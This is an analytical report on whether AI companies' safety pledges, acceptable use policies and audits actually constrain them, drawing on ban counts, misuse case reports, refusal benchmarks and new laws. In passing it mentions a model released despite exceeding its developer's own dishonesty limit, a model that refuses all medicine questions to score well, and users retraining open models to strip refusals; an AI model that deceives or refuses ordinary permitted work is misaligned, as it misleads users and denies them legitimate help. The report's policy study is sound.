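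*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) adds that Amodei would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's own paragraph on the delay in full, and that paragraph is about pretraining.

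Amodei cites no written commitment in that paragraph. He writes that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard before training the next generation of models, and that no safety incident had prompted the delay. So Anthropic did roughly what its old policy might have required, but by choice and on its own schedule. If a company will pause without having promised to, a pause by a company that did promise is weaker evidence that the promise caused it.

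It is hard to judge how much Anthropic lost by delaying. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders can't check whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's price change is weak evidence for a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier.

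Critics welcomed the delay but were not satisfied. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts the company.

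### How far to trust a handful of cases

Journalists are more likely to report a broken promise than a kept one, so the public record can make AI companies look less reliable than they are. Suppose that keeping a promise became expensive in 100 cases, and companies kept their word in 80. If journalists reported half of the 20 broken promises but only one in 20 of the kept ones, the public record would contain ten broken promises and four kept ones, and the companies would appear to break most of their promises.

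Companies create the opposite bias when they publicise their own sacrifices. Amodei can list the sales that Anthropic turned down, but outsiders can't tell which other sales it should have turned down.

Companies that make precise promises and publish their results are also overrepresented in the record of breaches. Critics caught xAI because it set a numerical threshold, ran the test and published the result. A company that promised only to take honesty seriously, or never tested for it, could release an equally dishonest model without breaking its word. If critics punish only visible breaches, companies will write vaguer promises.

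A revised promise is harder to interpret than a broken one, because the company may have learned something or may just want to escape the promise. One test is whether the company already knew its reasons for the change when it made the promise. By that test, Anthropic probably had both motives. It could not easily have known in 2023 that its capability thresholds would be so hard to measure, so that part of its explanation looks like learning. But the danger of falling behind less careful rivals was familiar, and the exit clause already dealt with one form of it. Anthropic also removed the part of the policy that could have burdened it most, just as its leaders expected to need it.

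The timing of a revision and what replaces the old promise are also informative. Anthropic revised its commitment before any model had clearly crossed one of the higher thresholds, explained the change at length and added new reports. xAI removed its limit after one model had exceeded it by more than 20 points. A company could show good faith by announcing a change months before it takes effect, or by keeping the old rule for models already in development.

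A kept promise is weak evidence that promises work unless somebody knows what the company would have done without it. In the ASL-3 case, an insider describes staff invoking the policy in everyday decisions, but outsiders have only the companies' brief explanations for GPT-6.1 Astra and the six-week delay. Better evidence may come from the outside evaluators who, according to Amodei, now work inside Anthropic with access meant to be much like an employee's. They could record how often a written commitment comes up when staff decide whether to train or release a model, and how often it changes the decision.

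## Acceptable use policies and measured misuse

Acceptable use policies directly prohibit misuse, so a fall in misuse would be the obvious sign that they work. No published study appears to have shown such a fall. Developers report how many accounts they ban and describe some of the operations they disrupt, but outsiders don't know how much misuse there is or how much there would be without the policies.

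### What the policies prohibit

All 30 policies in Klyman's 2024 survey ban illegal content, but the other bans they name vary widely. Twenty-six explicitly ban false or misleading information and 26 ban harassment, while only seven mention weapons and four mention eating disorders. Twenty-one explicitly ban material that harms children. Klyman thinks the higher count for misinformation suggests that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm. The difference could also come from drafting, because a general ban on illegal content already covers child abuse images but not most false claims.

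Anthropic's policy listed 69 prohibited uses, the most of any policy, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates listed six. Nine startups, including Anthropic and OpenAI, banned political uses such as campaigning and lobbying, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Baidu and DeepSeek banned content that subverts state power, in language taken from Chinese regulations.

These differences cause trouble for companies that distribute other developers' models. Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60% of Klyman's 127 categories. Amazon could apply the strictest rule in every category, but that would bar its customers from uses that most of the developers allow.

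Policies also change. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reported that the November 2026 version of Anthropic's policy dropped a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting and took journalism off the list of high-risk uses. The policy still bans deceiving voters. It now also covers networks of fake websites meant to influence AI answers and sustained abuse of Claude itself, and it requires that a qualified person be able to stop machinery controlled by Claude at any time.

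The policy requires that a qualified person review Claude's legal, medical and financial recommendations before anyone relies on them, and that recipients be told AI produced them. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, the previous version applied these requirements only to output that reached consumers. The current version applies them to anyone who uses Claude to make such recommendations.

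### How a written rule could reduce misuse

A developer can use its policy to decide what the model should refuse. Klyman notes that Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid harms that correspond to those in Meta's policy, and that OpenAI removed some erotic material from GPT-4's training data because its policy prohibited such content. A refusal also stops people who have never read the policy. But a developer could train the same refusals from an unpublished list. Public rules may still influence what goes on that list. Klyman argues that where developers share no strong norm against a use, they invest less in making models refuse it.

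Companies can use software to detect misuse, such as requests for malware, whether or not their terms of service mention it, and most could probably close an abusive account under general terms. A specific rule gives customers fair warning and makes a ban easier to defend on appeal.

The written policy matters much more in contracts with business customers. It requires a hospital that builds a treatment adviser on Claude to arrange for a qualified reviewer, and the hospital's lawyers will probably insist on one even if Anthropic never checks. But large customers may be able to negotiate exceptions, and those contracts are usually private. Anthropic says it may tailor its restrictions for some government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. It also lets security and life-science researchers apply for looser filters.

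A rule deters only users who know it and expect the developer to enforce it. Most users don't want to make malware or fake news sites, so a ban doesn't change their behavior. A professional criminal may know the rule and consider a closed account a minor inconvenience. The people most open to deterrence are probably in between, such as a marketing agency that would post fake reviews if nobody objected. In the tax experiment, the most effective oath named the exact act, whereas an acceptable use policy is a long list of rules that users accept once and may never read. A developer could instead show the relevant rule when someone makes a borderline request, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

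If misuse falls after a company adopts an acceptable use policy, the policy may have caused little of the decline. The company may have introduced better filters at the same time, and those would have worked without the policy.

### Counting banned accounts

Anthropic publishes figures on its bans every six months on its Transparency Hub. The figures below come from the February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 editions.

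| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. The page doesn't give the total number of accounts, so readers can't calculate what share Anthropic banned. No one knows how many accounts broke the rules without being caught. Anthropic's own detection systems determine which cases are counted.

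Even with a perfect count, the number of bans is hard to interpret because it depends on three things:

bans = users × share who misuse the model × share of misusers caught

Suppose a developer has a million users, and 1% of them misuse its model. It catches 20% of those and bans 2,000 accounts. The next year it bans 4,000. The increase could have several causes.

| What changed | Users | Misusers | Share caught | Bans |
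|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 1 million | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
| More misuse | 1 million | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 |
| Better detection | 1 million | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
| More users | 2 million | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 |
| Less misuse, much better detection | 1 million | 5,000 | 80% | 4,000 |

In the last row, bans doubled while misuse halved. Someone who saw only the number of bans might think the policy was failing, although it worked better that year than in any other.

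Anthropic's figures are also an imprecise measure of misuse. The 2025 editions describe bans for breaking the Usage Policy, but the 2026 editions also mention breaches of the company's terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. The 2026 totals could therefore include a student who did homework with Claude in an unsupported country as well as a criminal who used it to write malware. The figures are for accounts, not people, so one operator who opens 10,000 accounts with a script could add 10,000 bans. A larger share of appeals succeeded in 2026, which suggests that Anthropic's systems made more mistakes or that its staff reviewed appeals more generously.

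These explanations are hard to tell apart in reports of child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's reports to the American clearinghouse for such material rose from 421 in the second half of 2024 to 15,079 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic at first looked only for copies of known images, then added software that recognises new ones. That software produced 2,018 of the 2026 reports, while matches with known images produced 12,614, so the new software explains only a small part of the increase. The rest could come from more users, more thorough matching or more abuse. The totals are also hard to compare because their label changed from "pieces of content" to "reports".

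Most developers disclose less. Klyman cites transparency reports from 14 developers. Ten gave some general details of enforcement, and eight said whether users could appeal. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. That could mean that nobody broke the rules, that Google wasn't looking for violations, or that it acted under some other policy.

European law may make the counts more comparable. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) follows the required templates, though it covers only some features of Claude.ai. If other developers complete the same templates, readers will at least know that the companies are counting similar things.

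### Case reports and incident lists

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance systems built to identify dissidents and a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic calls these the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. They include only operations that Anthropic found and chose to publish. A rate of misuse can't be calculated from them without the total number of operations that used Claude, including those Anthropic never noticed.

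Only one of the cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable families of models. Stronger safeguards may have kept misusers away, but misusers also had little time to try these models. The Future of Life Institute notes that Fable 5 was released to the public only in June 2026 and that the US government ordered its suspension within days. Misuse of a new model may also take months to discover.

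OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of more than 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. That total includes only the networks OpenAI chose to report, and nobody knows how many others tried to misuse its models. It also depends on luck and connections. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the company began investigating a Cambodian scam group after a tip from WhatsApp. A developer without such contacts might have found nothing.

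These reports are still good evidence that monitoring can expose misuse in detail. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that ran invented American and Chinese immigrant personas on social media. Their operators also asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports, which revealed how they tried to avoid detection. OpenAI would not have seen any of this if the operators had run a downloaded model on their own computers.

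It is much less clear that disruption reduces total misuse. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement discredit Japan's prime minister. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that such actors may use different models for different parts of their work, and gives a Chinese influence operator as an example. OpenAI's full October 2025 report also describes a probably Russian operation that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. If a developer bans 100 operators and 60 of them move to a rival, misuse of the developer's own models falls by 100 operators, but total misuse falls by at most 40.

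A ban's value also depends on how much the banned operators lose. In October 2025, OpenAI saw operators mostly using AI to speed up old methods, so losing access might have done little more than slow them down. Anthropic's report of September 2026 describes the role of AI in cyber operations as moving "from assistant to orchestrator", with attackers working faster, on more targets and with fewer resources. A ban may hurt these attackers more, provided they can't find an equally capable model elsewhere.

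Incident databases record harms rather than enforcement actions, and only harms that became public, usually through journalists, police or lawsuits. They can't be used to calculate a misuse rate because they don't count the people who used the model safely or the harms that nobody connected with AI. But a single case can show where enforcement failed.

The Future of Life Institute's list includes one such case. OpenAI banned the account of an 18-year-old in Canada who, eight months later, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Employees had reportedly recommended telling the police, but OpenAI did not. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI failed to detect, and continued planning. OpenAI had noticed the danger and enforced its rules, but the ban alone did not stop the attack. OpenAI later made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible.

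In another case, South Korean prosecutors allege that a woman asked ChatGPT about lethal combinations of alcohol and sedatives and then poisoned three men, two of whom died. A developer would struggle to prevent this with a stricter rule, because many people ask about dangerous combinations so they can avoid them. Klyman similarly argues that bans on drug-related content can hinder organisations that try to make drug use less deadly.

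### What refusal tests measure

Researchers can avoid the missing denominator if they write the prohibited requests themselves. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) does this with 5,694 prompts in 314 categories of risk, taken from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Another model grades each answer as a refusal (1), an ambiguous response (0.5) or compliance with the request (0). The Future of Life Institute retrieved these average scores on May 31, 2026:

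| Company | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 | 0.94 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.86 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3.6 Max | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 0.78 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 0.77 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | 0.40 |

Google's score looks wrong because the same page gives Gemini between 0.81 and 0.85 in each of the four areas that make up the average.

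Companies with longer policies don't reliably score higher. In 2024, Mistral prohibited 38 uses, one of the longest lists among developers of open models, but its current model refuses least. xAI's Grok-1 and Alibaba's Qwen-VL were on Klyman's list of models released without an acceptable use policy, yet both companies' current models score far above Mistral's. A company can evidently write a detailed policy and release a model that doesn't follow it, although this comparison is rough because the policies and scores are two years apart and the companies may have rewritten their rules.

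AIR-Bench tests models against a combination of rules from many companies and governments, so a model can lose points for answering a request that its own developer allows, such as one for political campaign material. A higher score may also just mean that a model is more cautious. A model that refused every question about medicines would be useless to a pharmacist but would still do well on the prohibited prompts.

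*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises AIR-Bench for testing single exchanges, when real misusers can rephrase a request or split it into harmless-looking steps. It also criticises the benchmark for reporting no margins of error, an omission that matters much more for single categories than for overall scores. If the prompts were independent, a score of 0.86 would have a margin of about one percentage point across all 5,694 prompts, but some 16 points in a single category, which has only about 18.

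Its most important criticism is that AIR-Bench does not connect refusal rates with risk in actual use. Suppose one model receives a million prohibited requests and refuses 95% of them, while another receives 10,000 and refuses 80%. The first gives 50,000 prohibited answers and the second 2,000. AIR-Bench measures refusals on a set of requests chosen by researchers, so it doesn't show how often real users ask for such things or whether the answers help them do harm.

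### Open-weight models and behavioral-use licences

Once people download a model's weights, the developer can't watch what they do with it or close their accounts. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 has the best AIR-Bench score above, but the Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the frontier models that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral release openly. The score applies to the model as Z.ai released it, not to altered copies.

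Developers can still put restrictions in the licence. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) describes Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which let people use and modify a model but prohibit harmful applications. Anyone who shares a modified version generally has to pass on the restrictions. Meta's Llama licences and Google's Gemma licence also restrict use.

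Most of the popular open models have no use restrictions. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open-source licence cannot exclude any field of use, so a developer can't release a model under a standard open-source licence and also ban its use for weapons design.

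Restrictions on a model often disappear as other people reuse it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined about two million models on Hugging Face and found that modified versions tend to have looser licences than the originals, even when the original licence requires its terms to be passed on. It concludes that pressure toward openness influences developers more than fear of legal action.

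The losses look even greater when developers build models into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched GitHub for code that runs any of 9,112 popular models and found about 136,000 projects. Only 0.4% of projects using a model with an AI-specific licence kept a licence of that kind. Across all licence types, 35.5% of about 362,000 links between a model and a project broke the model's terms. In 85% of those breaches, the project replaced an AI-specific licence with a permissive one.

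But these figures measure how projects handle licence text, not whether anyone misuses the models. A project that drops the text may still use the model harmlessly, and copying it in full doesn't stop a criminal from writing phishing emails. The 35.5% also depends on how strictly one reads the licences. Under two older sets of compatibility rules, which were not designed for AI licences, only 1.1% and 3.2% of the same links count as violations. Many projects may also contain only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face. Anyone who runs that code still gets the model under its original licence, so these projects may not have removed any restriction in practice.

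Jewitt and colleagues estimate that developers could fix 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects by choosing a compatible licence. This suggests that most of the developers were careless or confused rather than determined to evade the rules. Better software could restore the missing licence text, but it could not make anyone follow it.

There appears to be no public record of a developer suing someone for breaking the use restrictions in an open-model licence. Such a case would be hard to win because the licences rely on copyright, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. Klyman also cites an argument that under RAIL licences, the original developer can't sue people who received the model from somebody else, and the person who passed it on has no duty to enforce the rules. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove models, but they have struggled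 to enforce their own policies across so many models.

Klyman still expects companies to comply, as with other acceptable use policies, but the restrictions probably do very little to stop an anonymous criminal.

### A study that could measure the effect

To find out whether a policy reduces misuse, researchers would need to know how often people misused a model before and after the policy changed. A simple comparison of the two periods could mislead them, because misuse that surged just before a ban may decline even without the ban. Anthropic says its latest update draws on misuse it had recently observed.

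Developers change their rules at different times, so researchers could use a staggered comparison to estimate a rule's effect. Suppose company A bans fake product reviews in March and company B does so in September. Until September, B shows what might have happened at A without the ban. If fake-review requests fall from 10 to 6 per 10,000 conversations at A over that period, and from 10 to 9 at B, the estimated effect is a fall of 3 per 10,000. After September, the researchers could check whether B's rate falls too. They could also track a kind of misuse that neither ban covers, such as malware. If malware requests at A fell just as much, something other than the new rule probably caused the fall.

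The policy change has to alter what users may do. Anthropic's new section on deceptive campaigns would be a poor test because the old policy already banned them. The end of the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting is more promising. Researchers could look for a rise in requests for such targeting after November 12, though they would have to allow for the American elections earlier that month.

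Outside auditors, not the developers, should measure the misuse. They would need random samples of all conversations, including those the company's software had not flagged, and should grade them without knowing the date or the company. Klyman suggests users could donate their chat logs, which would help measure accidental violations, but scammers are unlikely to donate theirs.

The samples would have to be large. If one conversation in 1,000 breaks a rule, auditors need about 47,000 conversations from before the change and another 47,000 from after it for an 80% chance of detecting that misuse has halved. If the rate is one in 100,000, they need about 4.7 million in each sample. Software could do the first sorting when auditors are looking for spam or fake reviews, but comparing samples would probably never work for something as rare as a serious attempt to build a biological weapon.

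Auditors could also estimate how much misuse a company catches by staging some themselves. With the developer's permission, they might open 200 accounts that behave like scammers' accounts and count how many the company bans. If it bans 80, its detection rate is about 40%, and 4,000 bans of real misusers would imply roughly 10,000 misusers in total. The estimate depends on how well the auditors imitate real scammers, who may be better at hiding.

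A developer could test the effect of the written rule separately from that of its filters and monitoring by showing a random half of new users a short notice that names a prohibited act and the penalty. The same filters and monitoring would apply to everyone, so any difference in attempted violations between the two halves would be the effect of telling people the rule. The experiment would cost little and would expose nobody to extra danger, because users who don't see the notice would have the same protection as now.

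Even if misuse clearly fell at one company, it might have moved to others, so researchers would also have to measure the harm itself. For example, they could count the fake reviews on shopping sites, whichever model wrote them.

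## How to tell a meaningful commitment from a costless one

People reading about a new AI safety pledge usually have only its text and a list of signers to judge it by. The evidence from tax games, chemical plants and AI companies suggests six questions to ask about a pledge.

### Six questions

1. Does it name a specific act? In the tax experiment, the oath that named the exact act raised honesty most.
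2. Can outsiders see whether the company did it? Facilities that promised American regulators to police themselves followed through more often when the regulators watched them closely.
3. Does someone other than the company judge the result? At PLOS ONE, where nobody compared the checklists with the papers, authors returned more than 90% of them and no paper met every item.
4. What does a breach cost? The chemical industry's Responsible Care program never expelled a member for falling short, and researchers found no resulting fall in toxic emissions.
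5. How hard is it to withdraw? Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause.
6. Does it require anything the company would not have done anyway? The law already covered three-quarters of what Responsible Care asked for when outside auditors arrived, and their arrival had no detectable effect on emissions.

Giving a pledge one point per question and adding up the points would be a mistake, because a bad answer to one question can cancel a good answer to another. xAI's limit on lying did very well on the first two questions, but the company lost little by exceeding it. A $10 billion penalty would be just as useless if nobody could detect a breach.

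A promise doesn't have to pass all six to be meaningful. Some of the honesty oaths worked without checks or penalties, but keeping them required almost no sacrifice. The questions about judges, penalties and withdrawal matter more when a promise is harder to keep.

The sixth question is the hardest to answer. A reader can at least check what the company was doing the month before it signed, and then try to describe a situation in which the promise would change its decision. Such a situation is easy to describe for a promise to pause, but very hard for a promise to "take safety seriously".

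### Four kinds of costly signal

Companies can make their promises more believable by making them costly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes four ways to do this in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report on how governments and companies can reveal their intentions for AI. The report defines costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. This is looser than Spence's condition that a signal must be less costly for those who have the quality it is meant to show.

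| Kind of signal | When the company pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | Promising in public to test its models |
| Sunk cost | At the start, whatever it does later | Building a large testing facility |
| Installment cost | Later, for as long as the commitment lasts | Submitting to continued outside verification |
| Reducible cost | At the start, but good conduct earns some of it back | Investing in models that people can interpret |

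Nearly all AI safety pledges are attempts by a company to tie its own hands. A company that keeps its pledge loses nothing extra by having made it, so the pledge's credibility depends entirely on what happens if the company breaks it.

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest (2026), explains two ways in which this can fail. The paper is about how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI against them, but both problems apply to companies too. First, the stakes may grow. A $500 million loss of reputation may deter a company from breaking a pledge when its next model is worth $300 million, but not when it is worth $20 billion. Second, the sender may change. A company that makes a sincere pledge may have a different chief executive, board and investors by the time the pledge becomes expensive to keep.

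A sunk cost shows that a company was willing to spend money, but it gives the company no reason to behave well afterward. Patell and Guest point out that an actor with bad intentions will pay such a cost and wait if the eventual prize is large enough.

Installment costs are harder to fake for long. The CSET report gives the example of Anthropic, which held back its first Claude model until another company had released a similar one. Anthropic could never recover the lost time. OpenAI had done something comparable in 2019 when, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, it called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release in full and released it in stages over the rest of the year. But such a delay also benefits the developer, because its fear of its own model is effective advertising.

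Reducible costs are the least familiar kind and come closest to meeting Spence's condition. Suppose a testing laboratory costs $50 million. A careful company that builds one saves $45 million on tests it would otherwise have bought from contractors, so its net cost is $5 million. A careless company would not have bought those tests, so its net cost is the full $50 million, ten times as much.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds installment and reducible costs to the two kinds already known in international relations, and tests all four in experiments. Each kind made a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. This is encouraging for cheaply adopted commitments, though the theory concerns states and nobody seems to have repeated the test with AI companies.

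### How far a signature should change a reader's mind

A signature is informative only if careful companies are more likely to sign than careless ones. Imagine 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones, so that a company picked at random has an even chance of being careful. If 90 of the careful companies and 80 of the careless ones sign a pledge, there are 170 signers:

chance that a signer is careful = 90 / (90 + 80) = 53%

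The signature has moved the estimate by three percentage points. Now suppose a stricter pledge attracts 60 of the careful companies and only 10 of the careless ones:

chance that a signer is careful = 60 / (60 + 10) = 86%

Signing the strict pledge is much stronger evidence that a company is careful, even though fewer careful companies signed it than signed the easy one. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely careful companies are to sign compared with careless ones. Careful companies were 6 times as likely to sign the strict pledge, but only 1.125 times as likely to sign the easy one. A reader who starts out thinking that one company in five is careful should raise that estimate to 60% for a company that signed the strict pledge, but only to 22% for one that signed the easy pledge.

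Of the 30 companies that refuse the easy pledge, 10 are careful (33%), compared with 40 of the 130 that refuse the strict one (31%). So refusing an easy pledge is about as strong a sign that a company isn't careful as refusing a strict one, even though signing the easy pledge is almost no evidence that a company is careful.

Several easy pledges together are not much better than one. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments, the September 2026 accord and the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the last of these are ten principles on developing AI responsibly, which include a promise of "a human-centred approach". If all four pledges were as easy as the one in the example, and companies decided on each independently, four signatures would raise the estimate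 from 50% to 62%. In practice, a company that signs one such pledge will probably sign the next, so later signatures add even less.

Keeping a pledge can be much stronger evidence that a company is careful than signing it. Suppose 90 careful companies and 80 careless ones sign an easy pledge that later becomes expensive to keep. If 80% of the careful signers and 20% of the careless ones keep it, 72 careful companies and 16 careless ones remain, so a company that kept its pledge has an 82% chance of being careful.

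These figures concern selection, not the effect of the pledge, which may be the reason that some of those 16 careless companies behaved better.

The percentages above are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A reader can still make a rough guess by asking why a careless company would refuse to sign. In 2023 a careless company evidently had little reason to refuse, since the signers' later compliance scores ranged from 13% to 83%.

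### Five commitments compared

| Question | 2023 promise on trust and safety teams | xAI's limit on lying | Anthropic's former promise to pause | September 2026 accord | Framework under California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific act? | No | Yes, a number on a named test | Yes, but with blurry thresholds | Yes for hiring an auditor, no for the audit | Depends on what the company writes |
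| Visible to outsiders? | Hardly | Yes, if xAI publishes the result | Partly | Hiring yes, findings unclear | The text yes, compliance partly |
| Outside judge? | No | No | No | An auditor that the company hires | State officials |
| Cost of a breach | Bad press at most | Bad press | Bad press, perhaps a lot | No announced penalty | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Withdrawal | Easy | Easy, and xAI did it | Easy, and Anthropic did it | Legally easy, politically awkward | Can rewrite the framework but not abolish it |
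| Anything extra? | Probably little | Yes, holding back a model | Yes, possibly a long halt | Varies by company | Publication, plus whatever it promises |

The promise on trust and safety teams is the weakest. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the sentence begins "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and goes on to cover safety research, privacy and children. "Generally" makes an already vague promise vaguer. A company could claim to have kept it by giving the team a bigger budget, a new title or a seat in a meeting. Even so, Wang and colleagues gave only two of the 16 signers the point for it.

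A vague commitment needs only small changes before outsiders can check it. For example, a company could write: "The head of trust and safety can block any release. Every six months we will publish how often this happened and how often the chief executive overruled the decision." A company that routinely ignores its safety staff would not want to sign this, though it is hardly longer than a vague promise to listen to them.

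xAI's limit and Anthropic's promise to pause show that a commitment can be specific and demanding and still not last. Both companies judged their own compliance and could change the rule alone. The Next Web describes Anthropic's current policy as a commitment to match its competitors' safety efforts, not to exceed them. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure risk against their competitors, standards across the industry could fall together, with each company correctly reporting that it is no worse than the others.

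### The September 2026 accord and its auditors

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (listed as xAI in some reports) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, they promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give the staff who oversee this enough power, undergo outside evaluation, and have an independent board committee review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement. The promise to empower staff has much the same weakness as its 2023 predecessor.

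In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord. Londono considered it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but wrote that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

One thing it left out was dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

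- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

This is a real improvement, because on January 1 any journalist can ask each company who its auditor is. But the pledges are still voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive no report for two years and still have met the deadline for hiring one.

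Oddly, the companies must also hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to apply, and the standards will be the companies' own. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes the auditor's job only as monitoring "model safety". That could mean months of testing with full access to the models, or a week of reading documents.

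In a commentary, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. It argues that some of the most important obligations the proposal appears to impose, including third-party audits, depend on other steps happening first.

An audit against a weak standard proves little, as the case of Responsible Care suggests. An auditor could certify that an AI company has a procedure for approving releases without checking whether it has ever stopped a release.

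Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution.

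The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Smoke is also much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. Even so, the experiment is a reason to worry about the accord, because each company hires its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat used to. The government could instead pick the auditors and pay them from a fund that all six companies pay into.

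Whether the accord adds anything depends on the company. Outside evaluators already work inside Anthropic, so it might meet the deadline by giving an existing arrangement a new name. A company with no such evaluators would have to do more. Readers can learn a good deal in January from what each company discloses about its auditor:

- who chose the auditor and whether the company can dismiss it
- which models it can test, including those the company uses only internally
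- what standard it applies and who wrote the standard
- whether it can publish its findings without the company's permission

No company promised the last of these in the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, so a company that promised it now would stand out.

### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

Three laws now give some legal force to safety frameworks.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Largest fine |
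|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 under the original timetable | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

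The framework SB 53 requires must also cover models a developer uses only internally. California's attorney general can seek a fine if a company breaks its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

The maximum fine of a million dollars is very little to these companies. In the earlier example, a company would lose $2 billion by holding back a model, which equals 2,000 maximum fines for releasing it. An official finding that a company broke its word could hurt more than the fine, because customers and courts would take it more seriously than a critic's blog post.

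The law also makes withdrawal a little harder. A company that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues had complained that without such a record, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. The company still decides what to change, so the rule makes a retreat visible but doesn't prevent it.

SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules as well as to punish. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, explains that a rule made too early may lock in a bad policy, while one made too late may leave people unprotected. The law lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose their reasons, and gives officials some power to check. California still has to settle which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework must be,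 and the fines will hardly matter if it accepts vague ones.

New York's law takes a similar approach, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, lists Illinois as a third state with such legislation. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

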